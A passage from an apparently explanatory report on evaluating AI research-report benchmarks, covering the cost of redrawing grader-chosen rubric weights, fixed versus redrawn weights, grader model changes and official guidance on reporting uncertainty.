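| Redraw the weights | 50 tasks × 3 models × 20 draws | 3,000 |
| Regenerate the rubrics twice | 100 calls to write them, 800 to grade with one model | 900 |
| Cross weights and verdicts | Saved results | 0 |
| Try equal and random weights | Saved results | 0 |
| Leave out each grader | Saved results | 0 |
| Compare with human ratings | Saved results and human work | 0 |
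| Total | | 7,500 |

The 60 sets of weights and nine sets of verdicts combine into 540 complete leaderboards. Regrading every report for each combination would take 216,000 calls. The weight calls are also much cheaper than the grading calls because they contain no reports. For the new rubrics, one grading run is enough for a rough estimate, since the maintainers can subtract the variance they measured in the repeat runs.

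The total number of calls depends heavily on how the grader works. *Autorubric* makes a separate call for each criterion and grader. With 25 criteria per report, that would raise grading from 4,400 calls to 110,000, while redrawing the weights would still take 3,000. As a rough guide to cost, Han and Kim paid $237 for 129,770 requests at batch prices, but their texts were far shorter than research reports.

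The human ratings would probably take the most time. DeepResearch Bench needed 225 hours of human rating for 200 reports, so rating all eight systems on 20 held-out tasks (160 reports) would take about 180 hours at the same pace.

Three weighting models are too few to estimate the standard deviation between models precisely, since its 95% interval extends to about six times the measured value. The maintainers should therefore publish the ranking under each model's average weights instead of relying on that estimate.

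An existing benchmark can start with a much smaller test. For DeepResearch Bench, generating 20 new sets of weights for each of the 100 tasks would take 2,000 short calls if one call produced all the weights for a task.

### Should a benchmark fix its weights or redraw them?

Fixing the weights makes it fairer to compare systems that the benchmark scored at different times. Suppose system A scores 8 for depth and 6 for readability, while B scores 7.5 and 6. If a draw moves 0.09 of the weight from readability to depth, A gains 0.18 points and B gains 0.135. With shared weights, the gap changes by only 0.045. If each system gets its own draw and 0.09 is the standard deviation, the random variation in the gap is

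$$\sqrt{0.18^2 + 0.135^2} = 0.225$$

Separate draws therefore make the gap five times as variable. Averaging over tasks reduces both figures, but the ratio stays the same.

Redrawing also lets developers select a favourable result. If they run the evaluation ten times and report only the best score, they gain about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Messing studied a similar problem on Chatbot Arena, where a developer might submit 27 versions of a model and publish the best. The expected gain was 56 Elo points with one grader and one prompt, but 32 with scores averaged across three graders and five prompts.

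However, fixed weights preserve any errors in the original draw. If the model gave readability too much weight on one task, the benchmark scores every system with that error until the weights change. Random errors mostly cancel over many tasks, but a consistent preference doesn't, even if the same model draws the weights again.

The best compromise is to draw many sets of weights from several models before scoring any system, then average them and keep the average fixed. Publishing the individual draws would let readers recalculate the rankings and see how much they vary. The maintainers can use later draws as tests without changing the official scores. If the average needs to change, they should release a new version and rescore every saved report.

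Publishing the weights lets developers train their systems to do well on the criteria that count most. To detect this, maintainers could keep the rubrics for some tasks private and check whether systems do unusually well on the tasks with public rubrics.

### When the grader changes

Fixed weights don't keep scores stable if the grader changes. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks and warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it. The same model can also behave differently on another provider's servers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance called *Best Practice* (2026). It attributes such differences to context limits and to quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and tells evaluators to record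 the model version, provider, settings and exact code version.

These records can't reveal a change that the provider doesn't disclose, so maintainers can look for one by regrading a fixed set of reports at regular intervals. Suppose a single report's score varies between gradings with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, as in the earlier calculation for RACE. With 40 reports, the average must change by more than about 1.4 points to stand out from this noise. With 400, it must change by more than about 0.5. The maintainers should also track how many verdicts change, because a grader that becomes stricter on some criteria and more lenient on others may leave the average unchanged.

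When a provider announces that it will retire a grader model, maintainers should grade all the saved reports with both the old and the new grader while both are available, then publish the two rankings. Subtracting the average difference between their scores would correct for a stricter grader but not for one that favours different systems. The new scores therefore need their own leaderboard and version number.

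If the weighting model becomes unavailable, the stored weights still work for the existing tasks, but any new tasks will get their weights from another model. Having several models weight the original tasks would show how much the change of model matters. Maintainers could avoid unannounced changes by running an open-weight model themselves, though the network warns that errors in self-hosting can also degrade a model's performance.

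### Official guidance on uncertainty

Official guidance supports much of this procedure but contains little about weights. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same rubrics and graders for every system and checking the graders against human judgments on a representative sample. It also recommends keeping the graders' full logs, reporting standard errors or intervals, and, where possible, choosing the number of tasks by power analysis, a calculation of how much data a test needs. The guidance is for people who run existing benchmarks and does not cover the design of new ones.

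*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft of voluntary practices. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items. It also warns that the analysis may leave out other factors, such as the prompt's format. The Princeton researchers ask that reports include the variation between runs on each task.

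A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), separates a system's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. According to NIST's *New Report*, two systems can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, because the second includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. Benchmarks with grader-chosen weights should similarly distinguish an interval that applies only to the stored weights from one that also covers other weights the model could have chosen.

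The difference can change which systems seem distinguishable. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard of AI agents, the published intervals included only variation across reruns of the same tasks, and separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing added variation from the tasks and from the software running the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing therefore advises treating intervals based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

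The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices such as country rankings, gives more direct advice on weights. It recommends testing how much the results depend on the choice of weights, although its views are not an official OECD position. In AI evaluation, NIST left both the weighting of indicators and better ways to carry uncertainty through to the final score for future work after its ARIA 0.1 pilot.

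Until there is a standard for grader-chosen weights, benchmark authors can state the conditions next to each result. For example, they could write, "System A leads B by 2.4 points (95% interval 0.9 to 3.9, allowing for variation across tasks of this kind). Three named models graded the reports with stored weights. B outscored A under 1 of 60 redrawn sets of weights."
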